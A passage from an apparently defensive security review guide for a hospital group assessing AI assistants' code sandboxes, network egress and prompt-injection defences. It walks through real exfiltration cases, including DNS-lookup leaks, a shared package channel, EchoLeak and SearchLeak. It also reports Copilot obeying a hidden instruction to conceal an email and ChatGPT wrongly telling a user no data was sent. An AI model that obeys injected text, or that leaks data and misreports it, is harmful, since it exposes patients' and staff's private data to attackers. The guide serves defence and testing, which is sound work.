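A script can also print the kernel's name. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the name identified gVisor, each microVM had its own kernel name, and the container had the same one as the host. A cloud customer does not know the host's kernel version, so this check can identify gVisor but may not distinguish a container from a microVM. The disks are a better clue, because the model and serial number of the server's physical drives were visible from the container but not from any of the microVMs.

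Finally, the reviewer should run a script that lists the files and settings it can read, and check them for tokens, keys or another user's data. Finding none is reassuring only about that session, because the vendor can change the sandbox without notice. The group should repeat these tests whenever Microsoft announces a new feature for the code interpreter, because a new feature made ChatGPT's shared container unsafe.

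## Finding and closing network routes out of the code interpreter

If hidden text in a patient's complaint leads Copilot to write a malicious script, the script can do harm without breaking out of its sandbox. It can already read the complaints that the ward manager uploaded, so it only needs a way to send them out. Security staff call any route by which data can leave an environment "egress". A microVM does not restrict egress, as Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* on Vercel's blog, so data can leave over the network even when the virtual machine works as designed.

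### What "no internet access" can mean

Vendors use this phrase, or something close to it, for quite different arrangements:

- The sandbox cannot connect to outside servers, but it can still look up their names.
- The sandbox can reach a few of the cloud provider's own services, such as file storage, and nothing else.
- The sandbox is in a private network with no link to the internet, but a service in that network has one.
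- The sandbox can connect only to destinations on an approved list.
- The sandbox can send nothing anywhere, and cannot look up names either.

Only the last of these is what most customers would understand by the phrase. Even then, the machine underneath may have a connection that the sandbox lacks, as in Copilot's case. A reviewer should therefore ask the vendor about each of these routes by name:

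- **Direct connections** to an outside server, by its name or its numeric address.
- **Name resolution.** The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into a numeric address. A server called a resolver handles the lookup, and if it does not know the answer, it passes the question on until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. Anyone who owns a domain can run that server. The name in the question can therefore carry data out, and the answer can bring instructions back.
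- **Package repositories**, from which scripts download libraries of ready-made code.
- **Other internal services**, such as storage and logging, that the sandbox needs or that nobody thought to close off.
- **Cloud metadata services.** A program on a cloud machine can ask a special local address for information about the machine, often including temporary credentials. This does not send data out, but the credentials may open another route.
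- **Allowlisting proxies.** A proxy passes on only those requests that go to approved destinations. An approved destination may still accept uploads from anyone or forward what it receives.

Data can also leave through links and images in the assistant's answers or through connected apps, and the sandbox's network rules don't affect those routes.

### ChatGPT's name lookups

OpenAI described ChatGPT's code interpreter as unable to make direct outbound network requests. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) confirms that ordinary connections from the container failed. But name lookups still worked, and the researchers used them to send data to their own server.

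An attacker first had to get one malicious prompt into the victim's conversation, perhaps by advertising it online as a productivity trick, or build the instructions into a custom GPT. Each new message could then leak whatever the attacker chose to receive, including the user's own words, text from uploaded files or the model's conclusions. In one demonstration, a user gave a "personal doctor" GPT a PDF of laboratory results, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment.

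ChatGPT normally asks the user before a GPT sends data to an outside service, but here it showed no warning. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. According to Check Point, the model assumed that the container could not send data out, so it did not recognise the transfer. The researchers could also run commands in the container and receive the results directly on their server, bypassing ChatGPT's safety checks.

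A lookup carries very little data, but an attacker may not need much. If each lookup carried 100 characters, a one-page summary of the ward's complaints (about 3,000 characters) would take 30 lookups. The model can write the summary itself, so the attacker does not have to move the original files.

Check Point reported the flaw to OpenAI, which said it had already found the underlying problem. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its account on 30 March. According to The Hacker News (2026), there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously. Check Point's account does not describe what OpenAI changed, so customers cannot tell from it whether the containers now have no resolver or a filtered one.

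### Amazon's sandbox mode

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a set of services for companies that build their own AI agents. Its code interpreter has three network modes. Public mode gives full internet access. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, originally advertised sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". VPC mode runs it in a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer configures.

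The security company BeyondTrust found that code in sandbox mode could look up any outside name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the same route separately. The dates come mainly from BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the route to AWS |
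| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a first fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix; Unit 42 sends its own report |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decides to change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 7 April 2026 | Unit 42 publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the route |

None of these attacks broke out of the microVMs that ran the code. The data an attacker could steal depended on the role the customer had attached to the code interpreter, which is the identity its code uses to access other AWS services. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AgentCore's starter kit could read every storage bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account. Unit 42 argues that the word "sandbox" made this worse, because customers who trusted it attached roles they would never have given to an interpreter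 with internet access.

AWS rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and sent BeyondTrust's researcher a $100 gift card. It said publicly that the service was "operating as expected", that sandbox mode resolved domain names so code could reach Amazon's S3 file storage, and that customers who wanted complete network isolation should use VPC mode. Customers had asked for S3 access, and programs find S3 by name, but this only required sandbox mode to resolve Amazon's names. It now appears to resolve only those.

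In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala (2026) ran the same script in all three modes on 26 April. In sandbox mode, only the names of Amazon's services resolved. Of the addresses tried, the code could connect only to S3.

The result was worse in VPC mode, where code running in Gebala's private network could still resolve google.com even though the network had no internet connection. By default, such a network uses Amazon's resolver, which looks up any name whether or not the network is connected to the internet. After Gebala added a DNS firewall that allowed only Amazon's names, the same script could no longer resolve outside ones. Gebala did not set up an outside server to receive data, but BeyondTrust and Unit 42 had already shown that DNS lookups could carry data out.

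So by late April, a customer who had followed the advice to switch to VPC mode and done nothing else had moved from a mode where the route was closed to one where it was open. AWS had told Unit 42 that customers could add the DNS firewall, but that is a separate step and easy to miss. Gebala suspected that Unit 42 might have tested public mode instead. BeyondTrust's dates suggest a simpler explanation, since AWS had closed the route 11 days before Gebala's test.

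Sandbox mode still leaves a network route out through S3. Gebala notes that hostile code could in theory copy data into an outsider's storage if the role allowed it, though the test did not go that far. AWS now describes the mode as having "limited external network access". Its compliance rule for code interpreters, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any custom interpreter in public or sandbox mode.

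Unit 42 also found that AgentCore's metadata service gave out the role's credentials without requiring a session token. AWS began to require one for newly deployed agents on 14 February 2026. This helps when an outsider tricks an agent's web application into fetching the metadata service's address. It does little for a code interpreter, because hostile code running there can request the token itself. Giving the role almost no permissions protects a code interpreter better.

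### The package service that ChatGPT accounts shared

Containers of different ChatGPT accounts could exchange data through an internal package service running Artifactory, which scripts needed to download libraries without an internet connection. According to ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, each container's credentials allowed it to download packages and also to change the descriptive notes attached to them, which a container belonging to another account could read.

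This broke the separation between accounts. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT gave the victim an ordinary answer to an ordinary question while it also fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it where the attacker's account could collect it. The stolen mail did not have to cross the public internet, so a monitor that watched only the containers' outside connections would have missed it.

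The attack worked only if the victim pasted a malicious prompt, opened a shared conversation that contained one, or used a malicious custom GPT. The attacker could then obtain only what was in the conversation and what the connected apps could read, though this could be a great deal for a hospital manager with a connected mailbox.

The press reported Check Point's findings in September 2026. The channel had stopped working by the time Check Point finished its report, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). The article adds that OpenAI confirmed it had retired the service. TechRadar reports that Check Point warned other assistants may have the same design. ChatGPT's scripts still need libraries, so the hospital group should ask what replaced the service and whether accounts share the replacement.

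### Vercel's approved destinations

OpenAI and Anthropic also reported in 2026 that model test environments they had believed were closed had a route out (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). In August, Vercel responded to such incidents by offering $1 million in rewards to anyone who could break its sandbox. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, the challenge covered the sandbox's firewall as well as its virtual machines. Vercel (2026) set 1 September as the closing date.

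Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation calls the firewall "a critical tool to prevent data exfiltration". The firewall runs on the host, where code in the microVM cannot switch it off. Customers can allow all traffic, which is the default, block all traffic including DNS, or allow only approved destinations.

On 12 October the security start-up AIR published a way to bypass the approved list. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the weakness lay in how servers handle digital certificates, the files that prove a computer's identity. Code in the sandbox could make an approved server send data to an unapproved one. The sandbox never connected to the unapproved server, so the firewall detected only permitted traffic. Anything the sandboxed code could read was at risk, including credentials.

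AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to The Record's request for comment. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. The flaw appeared to be longstanding, so it was probably present while the reward programme was running. This flaw is separate from the Linux kernel flaw that affected Vercel's sandboxes the same month.

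Vercel's documentation had already described a related limit in September. For an ordinary approved destination, the firewall reads only the server name at the start of an encrypted connection, without decrypting the request that follows. If several websites share a hosting service, a connection that names an approved site may carry a request to another. Many hosting services reject such mismatched requests, but the firewall does not block them by default. Vercel recommends approving narrow, single-purpose names or adding a rule that has the firewall decrypt and check requests.

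The documentation also warns that if customers approve only IP address ranges, their sandboxes can still look up any domain name, even if every range is private. Gebala found much the same in Amazon's VPC mode.

### What each remedy breaks

| Remedy | What it closes | What it breaks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resolver | Name lookups | Anything that finds a server by name, including package downloads and cloud storage | Connections to numeric addresses, unless the firewall blocks them too |
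| Filtering resolver | Lookups of names that are not on the list | Scripts that need a name nobody has listed | Whatever the listed destinations accept or pass on |
| Package mirror per tenant | Exchanges between tenants through a shared mirror | Little for users, but the vendor must store and update many copies of the same packages | Exchanges between users in one tenant, and the mirror's own internet connection |
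| Read-only credentials | Messages left in the package service | Scripts that publish packages, which office work rarely needs | Faint signals, such as whether the service already holds a particular package |
| Proxy that inspects destinations | Requests to unapproved sites, including some inside encrypted connections | Programs that do not trust the proxy's certificate, and some database connections | Misuse of approved destinations, and faults in the proxy |

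For an office assistant, a code interpreter with no DNS resolver and no other network connections is the best choice. Its scripts rarely need more than the uploaded file and some common libraries, which the vendor can install in advance. AgentCore's code interpreter, for example, comes with more than 270 third-party packages. Without a network, scripts cannot fetch a web page or an unusual library, though the assistant may be able to do either through a separate tool.

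A filtering resolver is a better fit for an agent that the hospital group builds itself and that may need to reach a database or a storage service. The basic version of Amazon's DNS firewall costs $0.60 per million lookups. If 5% of the group's 80,000 daily prompts ran code and each run made ten lookups, the group would pay about $0.72 a month. Rules that try to detect data hidden in lookups cost another $0.16 an hour, or about $115 a month, for each private network. Maintaining the list of allowed names is a larger burden than the fees, because a script that needs an unlisted name fails, and staff may respond by asking for a broad exception.

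Read-only credentials are the easiest fix for the package service and should be in place whether or not each tenant has its own mirror. Separate mirrors also guard against a mistake in those credentials, but they would not have stopped one user from sending data to another in the same hospital group.

The service can also allow access to the package repository while it sets up the sandbox, then block it before any code from the model runs. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes how its customers can do this without restarting the sandbox, and Vercel offers a similar feature. This approach works only if the service knows in advance which libraries the code will need.

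An inspecting proxy allows the finest control. Cloudflare's version runs outside the sandbox, decrypts web traffic with a certificate made for that sandbox and can block every destination not on a list. It can also add a password or key to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, so the code can use the credential without having access to it. Such a proxy would probably not have passed on the certificate in AIR's attack, because it opens its own connection to the approved server. Smalley does not mention whether AIR tested this.

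A proxy that holds credentials is a valuable target. In Docker Sandboxes, a tool for running coding agents, a flaw in the proxy's authorisation check could send keys to destinations that customers had not approved. The flaw (CVE-2026-136998) affected 13 integrations, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*. Docker released a patch on 30 November 2026. A change to a third-party add-on could trigger the leak without new approval from the developer, so an approved list that was correct at first still needs checking after each update.

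The proxy's location matters too. Vercel and Cloudflare put theirs outside the sandbox. InfoQ's *Run Untrusted AI Agent Code Safely with Azure Container Apps Sandboxes* describes a Microsoft product that blocks outbound traffic by default but enforces its approved list at a proxy "inside the sandbox". That may only be loose wording, but if it is accurate, a customer should ask what stops hostile code with full control of the sandbox from altering the proxy.

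### An acceptance check

The hospital group can test most of these routes with harmless scripts, a small web server and a domain it owns. It should record every request to the server and every lookup of the domain, and judge the results from those records rather than from what the script prints. In BeyondTrust's first test, the command in the sandbox appeared to fail, but the lookup had already reached the researchers' server.

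The reviewer should first run each script on an ordinary laptop to confirm that the records work, because a broken test looks the same as a closed route. The checks start with the simplest route, open internet access, because the later checks hardly matter if the sandbox has it.

1. **Direct connections.** The script tries to reach the group's server by name and then by numeric address. *Sign of failure:* any visit in the server's record, even if the script reports an error.
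2. **Name resolution.** The script looks up a random, invented name under the group's domain. The reviewer needs a new name each time, because resolvers remember earlier answers and may not pass on a repeated question. *Sign of failure:* the invented name appears in the domain's record.
3. **Package repositories.** The script installs a small public library that the sandbox does not already have. *Sign of failure:* the installation succeeds although the vendor promised no network access. If the vendor does offer packages, the reviewer should ask whether tenants share the service and whether the sandbox's credentials are read-only. With the vendor's permission, the reviewer can also leave a harmless note from one trial tenant and look for it from another. The check fails if the note turns up.
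4. **Other internal services.** The reviewer asks for a list of every service the sandbox can contact and compares it with the addresses in the sandbox's own settings. *Sign of failure:* an address that the vendor did not list. Scanning the vendor's network for more needs permission.
5. **Metadata service.** The script asks the cloud's metadata address which role the sandbox has. *Sign of failure:* a working credential for a role that can read anything beyond the task's own files. One refusal does not prove that the service is closed. In Gebala's test of sandbox mode, the older form of request failed while the newer form still worked.
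6. **Approved lists.** The reviewer first sets an empty list and then a list with one approved site, and each time tries to reach the group's server. Tuttle mentions that an empty list can fail open, which means it allows everything. *Sign of failure:* any visit to a server that is not on the list.
7. **Approved destinations.** If the group runs one of the approved servers, it compares that server's outgoing connections with the times of the sandbox sessions. *Sign of failure:* the server contacts an unfamiliar address during or just after a session. The sandbox's own logs would not show this.

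For Copilot, the group can run the checks for direct connections, name resolution and the metadata service by asking the assistant to execute each script and return the raw output. If the model refuses, the reviewer should rephrase the request or ask Microsoft for a supervised test. The approved-list checks apply mainly to agents the group builds itself, because the group does not control Copilot's firewall.

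The group should repeat the checks in every network mode and region it uses, and run the name resolution check at least weekly. AWS's first fix for AgentCore lasted 16 days at most, so a customer whose sandbox mode passed in the first week of November 2025 could have failed the same test by the end of the month.

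## Limiting the damage when the assistant follows instructions hidden in content

Anyone can write to the ward manager, so suppose one of last month's complaints contains hidden text telling an assistant to find the notes of a colleague's disciplinary hearing and send them to an outside address. The manager asks Copilot to summarise the complaints, and the model follows these instructions. The manager is allowed to open every file the model requests, so Microsoft Graph returns them all. The notes are sent to a stranger even though every permission check gave the correct result.

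Permissions determine who may read a document, but not where its contents may go afterwards. Organisations leave that to their staff's judgement. A ward manager, for example, knows not to forward disciplinary notes to a stranger. A model cannot reliably tell the manager's instructions from an attacker's. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post for developers from June 2026, gives the rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do through a model's mistake or for an attacker.

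### Willison's condition for data theft

The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an assistant is vulnerable to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can communicate with the outside world. The theft requires all three. An assistant that reads private files and hostile mail may still obey the attacker, but it cannot leak the data if it has no way to send anything. An assistant that browses the web without access to private files has no private data to leak.

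The hospital group bought its office assistant to read private files, and the assistant must also read mail from outside to summarise patients' complaints. That leaves blocking the ways it can send data out, which is hard because there are so many. Willison counts any request to a web service, any image the assistant loads and any link it offers the user. Images and links are easy to overlook because they don't look like ways to send data. But a web address can contain extra text, and whoever runs the server at that address receives the text with the request.

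Willison's condition covers only data theft. An assistant that can change records could follow an attacker's instructions to delete next week's rota, even with no access to private data and no way to send data out. Data theft also doesn't require sending data outside the organisation. If the attacker is an employee, the assistant could leak data to them in a comment on a page that all staff can read.

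Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the researchers had used.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak the recipient's data. The recipient did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked when they later asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

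Copilot had several protections against this kind of attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how each one failed, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) gives a similar account.

| Protection | Purpose | Why it did not contain the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The user's permissions | Limit what Copilot can read | They worked as designed, because the victim was entitled to read the data |
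| Injection classifier | Keep hostile text away from the model | The email read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient |
| Filter on links and images in answers | Remove those that point to outside sites | It recognised the usual way of writing them but missed an alternative one |
| Approved list of image sources | Stop the browser from contacting unknown servers | The list included a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch outside pages on request |

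The classifier and the filter both had to recognise harmful content, and each missed a form that its designers had not considered. The approved list, which did not have to recognise an attack, failed because a trusted server passed the data on, as happened with Vercel's approved destinations. Copilot also followed an instruction not to mention the email, so the victim saw nothing that pointed to it.

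Because the boundary between Copilot's answer and the outside world had failed, the attack exposed whatever Copilot had gathered for the conversation, which could include mail, documents and earlier messages. Microsoft began repairs before deploying the full fix on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report. It published its advisory on 11 June, told customers they did not need to do anything, and said it had no evidence of real attacks.

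Willison regards EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. His list of those attacks makes it hard to accept Reddy and Gujral's view that earlier attacks were largely theoretical and that EchoLeak was the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from a production system. EchoLeak was new in that it needed no click and got past so many protections at once.

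### SearchLeak

Microsoft had closed the routes that EchoLeak used. Thirteen months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another theft from Copilot, this time through the version that searches a company's mail and files. Varonis, a data security company, combined three weaknesses:

- Copilot treated text inside a link to its own search page as if the user had typed it.
- Copilot made its answers safe to display only once they were complete, but the browser was already displaying them as they arrived.
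- The approved list of image sources included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which would fetch outside addresses on request.

The victim had to click once on a genuine microsoft.com link, which ordinary link checks would pass. The attack could then reach the victim's mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive. In Varonis's demonstration it stole only the subject line of an email, but a subject line can contain a one-time security code for another account.

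The last weakness is nearly the same as the one in EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams. Microsoft had either not checked the rest of its approved list for addresses that fetch outside pages, or had missed this one. Closing individual routes had therefore not stopped this kind of attack, though it had made it harder, since Varonis needed all three weaknesses and a click while EchoLeak needed only an email. Microsoft has continued to make repairs since then, and Infosecurity Magazine has reported three more zero-click flaws in Copilot.

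Microsoft patched SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) and rated it critical. According to The Next Web, Microsoft assigned the CVE number on 4 June, 11 days before Varonis published its findings. Varonis advises security teams to treat every approved domain that fetches user-supplied URLs as a route through which data could leak, and to filter answers when they are displayed.

A customer cannot inspect Microsoft's list, but it can ask whether anyone has searched the list for such domains. As part of its network checks, the hospital group can also ask the assistant to show an image from the group's own server. If the server receives a request for the image, the direct route is open. If it doesn't, an indirect route like those through Teams and Bing may still exist.

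### Classifiers that look for injections

A classifier examines incoming text and blocks anything that resembles an injection. It is cheap, needs no changes to the assistant, and doesn't restrict users unless it blocks harmless text by mistake. But attackers can adapt to it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which attackers who adapted to each defence got past 12 defences in one study and all eight in the other. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that a defence tested only on a fixed set of attacks should not be called robust.

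Newer models resist hidden instructions better, so old tests give reassuring results. When *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) ran a selection of established tests on a recent model, no attack succeeded, even without a defence. In newly generated tests, 17.5% of attacks succeeded. Two detectors, DeBERTa and PromptArmor, each cut this to 7.5%, but assistants protected by PromptArmor completed 90% of their tasks and those protected by DeBERTa only 40%. Another defence, MELON, let through 20%, slightly more than no defence. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so each detector probably stopped four attacks out of seven. That is too few to rank the products, but enough to show that a good detector helps and a bad one can keep an assistant from completing most of its tasks.

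False alarms would also be a problem at the hospital group's scale. The group has 800,000 search results to judge each day, so a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would remove about 800 harmless ones. Patients' complaints would be among the results most likely to be removed, because they often contain requests to forward or send something. EchoLeak's email used similar language, so a classifier strict enough to catch it would also block some ordinary letters.

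Willison is suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker can retry, and if each email independently had a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success after 45 emails would be 90%. A classifier is still worth having because it stops careless attackers and alerts security staff, but a reviewer should not count it as containment.

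### Fixed limits: OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Fixed limits switch off capabilities in advance, whatever the model decides. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a setting for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI extended it to personal and small-business accounts in June. It does not try to keep hidden instructions away from the model. It closes network routes through which a deceived model could send data out. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page as of early December 2026, lists the effects:

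| Capability | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be old or missing |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research (long, automated web research) and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users cannot give it network access |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, but ChatGPT can still analyse files the user uploads |
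| File uploads, memory, sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Image generation | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |
| Apps in an organisation's managed workspace | The administrators choose |

If hidden text tells ChatGPT to visit an attacker's page and put a patient's name in the address, a live visit delivers the name. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT looks for a stored copy of the page instead, and the request never leaves OpenAI's network. The ban on deep research closes the route used by ShadowLeak, an earlier attack described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. In that attack, an email made ChatGPT's research agent search a connected Gmail account and visit an address that carried the results. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own monitoring could have missed it. The researchers who found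 ShadowLeak reported success in every repeated test.

#### Choosing apps

On personal and small-business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any app action that conflicts with its protections. In a managed workspace, such as the hospital group's, it does not switch off every app. Administrators create a Lockdown Mode role, assign staff to it and choose which apps, and which actions within each app, those staff may use. An organisation that assigns the role without choosing the permitted apps and actions may therefore leave a route open that OpenAI would have closed for an individual.

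OpenAI recommends against any action in an app the organisation does not trust, and against write actions in a trusted app if administrators cannot be sure who will see the result. It assigns medium risk to read actions in trusted apps, searches of an administrator-managed index, and write actions whose results only trusted people can see. Read actions can still gather data for an attacker to steal, but they are less likely than write actions to send it out.

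The middle group needs the most care. Suppose the hospital group lets ChatGPT add comments to a project board. If only ward staff can see the board, a comment with a patient's details is a breach of confidentiality within the hospital. If a supplier also has an account there, the comment exposes those details outside the hospital. The administrators have to know who can see each board, and keep checking as people join.

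OpenAI warns that enabled apps, "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" and undiscovered techniques may leave some risk. Hidden text in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. The list of restrictions also omits ordinary links in an answer, which a user might click. OpenAI says it has separate protections against data theft through web addresses, and a reviewer should ask whether they cover such links.

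#### What staff lose

OpenAI designed the setting for a small number of users, such as executives and security teams, and says most users do not need it. That advice suits the hospital group reasonably well. Suppose the hospital group assigns the role to 400 people in personnel, finance, patient safety and senior management, or one in 20 staff. They mostly use the assistant to summarise internal documents and draft from them, and they can keep doing that with a read-only SharePoint app.

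A pharmacist would lose more, because stored pages may omit a drug-safety warning issued that morning, and an answer based on an old page could harm a patient. The group could give such staff two separate assistants, one that reads internal files but has no live web access and one that browses freely but has no access to internal files. Neither meets all three parts of Willison's condition. Staff have to copy text between the two by hand, which is tedious and lets them paste private data into the wrong one, but hidden text cannot trigger the copying.

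A fixed limit is also as easy to test as an access rule. The hospital group can check whether ChatGPT still loads an image or opens a live page, whereas testing a classifier shows only how it handles the attacks the group tried.

### Tracking where data came from

Fixed limits block harmless actions along with harmful ones. A third kind of defence allows or blocks each action according to the origin of the data behind it. Two well-known examples, CaMeL and FIDES, build on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and uses tools without reading untrusted text, while a second, "quarantined" model reads the text but has no tools.

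In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program before the system reads any untrusted data, so hidden text cannot add steps to the program (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). An interpreter runs the program and records each value's sources and permitted readers. A policy then uses these records to allow or deny each tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

FIDES comes from Microsoft. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let the planning model work step by step and look at untrusted text if it must, in exchange for losing some of its freedom to act. Suppose the ward manager asks an agent built this way to summarise last month's complaints and email the summary to the chief nurse:

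1. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. The manager's request counts as trusted. The complaints are untrusted, and only their senders and recipients may read them.
2. The planning model fetches the complaints. Their labels are stricter than those of the conversation so far, so FIDES puts the text in a store and gives the planner only a name for it, called a variable. The planner never sees the hidden instructions.
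3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable with the same strict labels.
4. The planner proposes an email to the chief nurse with the second variable as its text.
5. Before the email tool runs, a policy engine checks the labels. The decision to send and the choice of recipient came from the manager's request, so the engine allows the email.

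If the planner had read the complaints itself, the whole conversation would have become untrusted, and the engine would have blocked the email or asked the manager.

Data derived from several sources is labelled trusted only if every source is, and only people who may read every source may read the result. In Microsoft's example of an office leak with no attacker, Alex's agent reads a confidential email from Priya and a question from Marco, who may not yet see Priya's figures. Any reply based on both may be read only by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking.

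A second possible policy is to require every recipient to be on the list of permitted readers. Used alone, it would not stop hidden text from steering the agent, but it would limit where the data could go. For the hospital group, requiring both policies would block the email to the chief nurse, who did not receive the original complaints. The first policy alone lets the manager knowingly share something with a new person but prevents an attacker from making the agent do so.

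Some requests depend on what the untrusted text contains, for example "if any patient asks for a meeting, book one". FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and the planner is allowed to see that answer because one bit can't carry instructions. An attacker could still make the answer wrong. The quarantined model can also leave the worst complaint out of a summary, and no label would show the omission.

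#### Results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 36 attacks. The planner was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The table gives their count of successful attacks, excluding misjudged cases. The task figures are averages across the four settings, measured without attacks.

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
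|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks, and hiding text in variables let the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks had blocked. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks, compared with 8 points more with GPT-4o. Some tasks failed by design, including many banking tasks that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

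#### Replies

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found the same trade-off. With policy checks on, every attack failed and usefulness collapsed. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model, so CaMeL's separation of its two models did little by itself. The paper also found that four independent systems had trouble with similar cases, such as a user telling the agent to do whatever a document says, and it treats these cases as a limit of the whole approach. If a hospital manager asks an agent to "follow the steps in the supplier's setup guide", the supplier's text becomes part of the manager's instructions, and no system can then separate them.

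Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, object that labels only become stricter, so an agent that has read untrusted text can be stuck for the rest of its task. Their system lets the agent open a temporary branch to read the text, return a few fixed fields such as a number or a category, and discard the rest. It also checks a tool call against the data the tool is about to read, because a check that considers only earlier data could pass a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. APPA completed 64–91% of tasks on two benchmarks, and none of the attacks in 1,320 guarded runs succeeded. Two FIDES set-ups on the same business tasks completed 36–46% and let through 26–35% of attacks.

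That comparison favours APPA more than it should. APPA's creators wrote the FIDES policies, which did not cover several of the rules that the business tasks tested, and the corresponding author works at Archestra, which has its own interest in agent security. The runs also repeated only 20 or 24 task designs. The result still shows that data-flow tracking protects only against what its policies describe, so someone has to write them well.

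Tracking can also use many more tokens. In agents that operate a computer's screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a CaMeL design added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, while a FIDES design added 29.6 times because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step. An assistant that answers short questions would take fewer steps and should need fewer extra tokens.

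#### Availability

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also added experimental support for FIDES to GitHub's command-line coding assistant. Neither announcement lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as using FIDES, so the hospital group could currently apply it only to agents it builds itself.

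Microsoft acknowledges that a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. If the group connected its incident-reporting system without labeling it, text that a member of the public typed into a form could direct the agent. A label can also overstate how trustworthy internal data is. Microsoft and GitHub mark everything in a private code store as trusted, and a hospital that treated internal mail the same way would trust messages sent from a colleague's stolen account.

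Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, but SearchLeak submitted the attacker's words as the user's message, so it would have passed the check on who gave the instruction. The check on permitted readers could still have stopped the theft if the system treated displaying an image as sending data out. Microsoft suggests treating links to hosts outside an approved list that way, but Bing was on the list. An organisation that adopts data-flow tracking therefore still needs a short approved list.

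### When human approval helps

Many assistants ask the user before they send, delete or buy anything. These prompts can work when they are rare, the action matters, and they show what the user needs to judge it. A prompt warning the ward manager that the assistant is about to send disciplinary notes to an unknown address would probably stop the theft. EchoLeak and SearchLeak triggered no such prompt, because the outgoing request was only an image loading in an answer.

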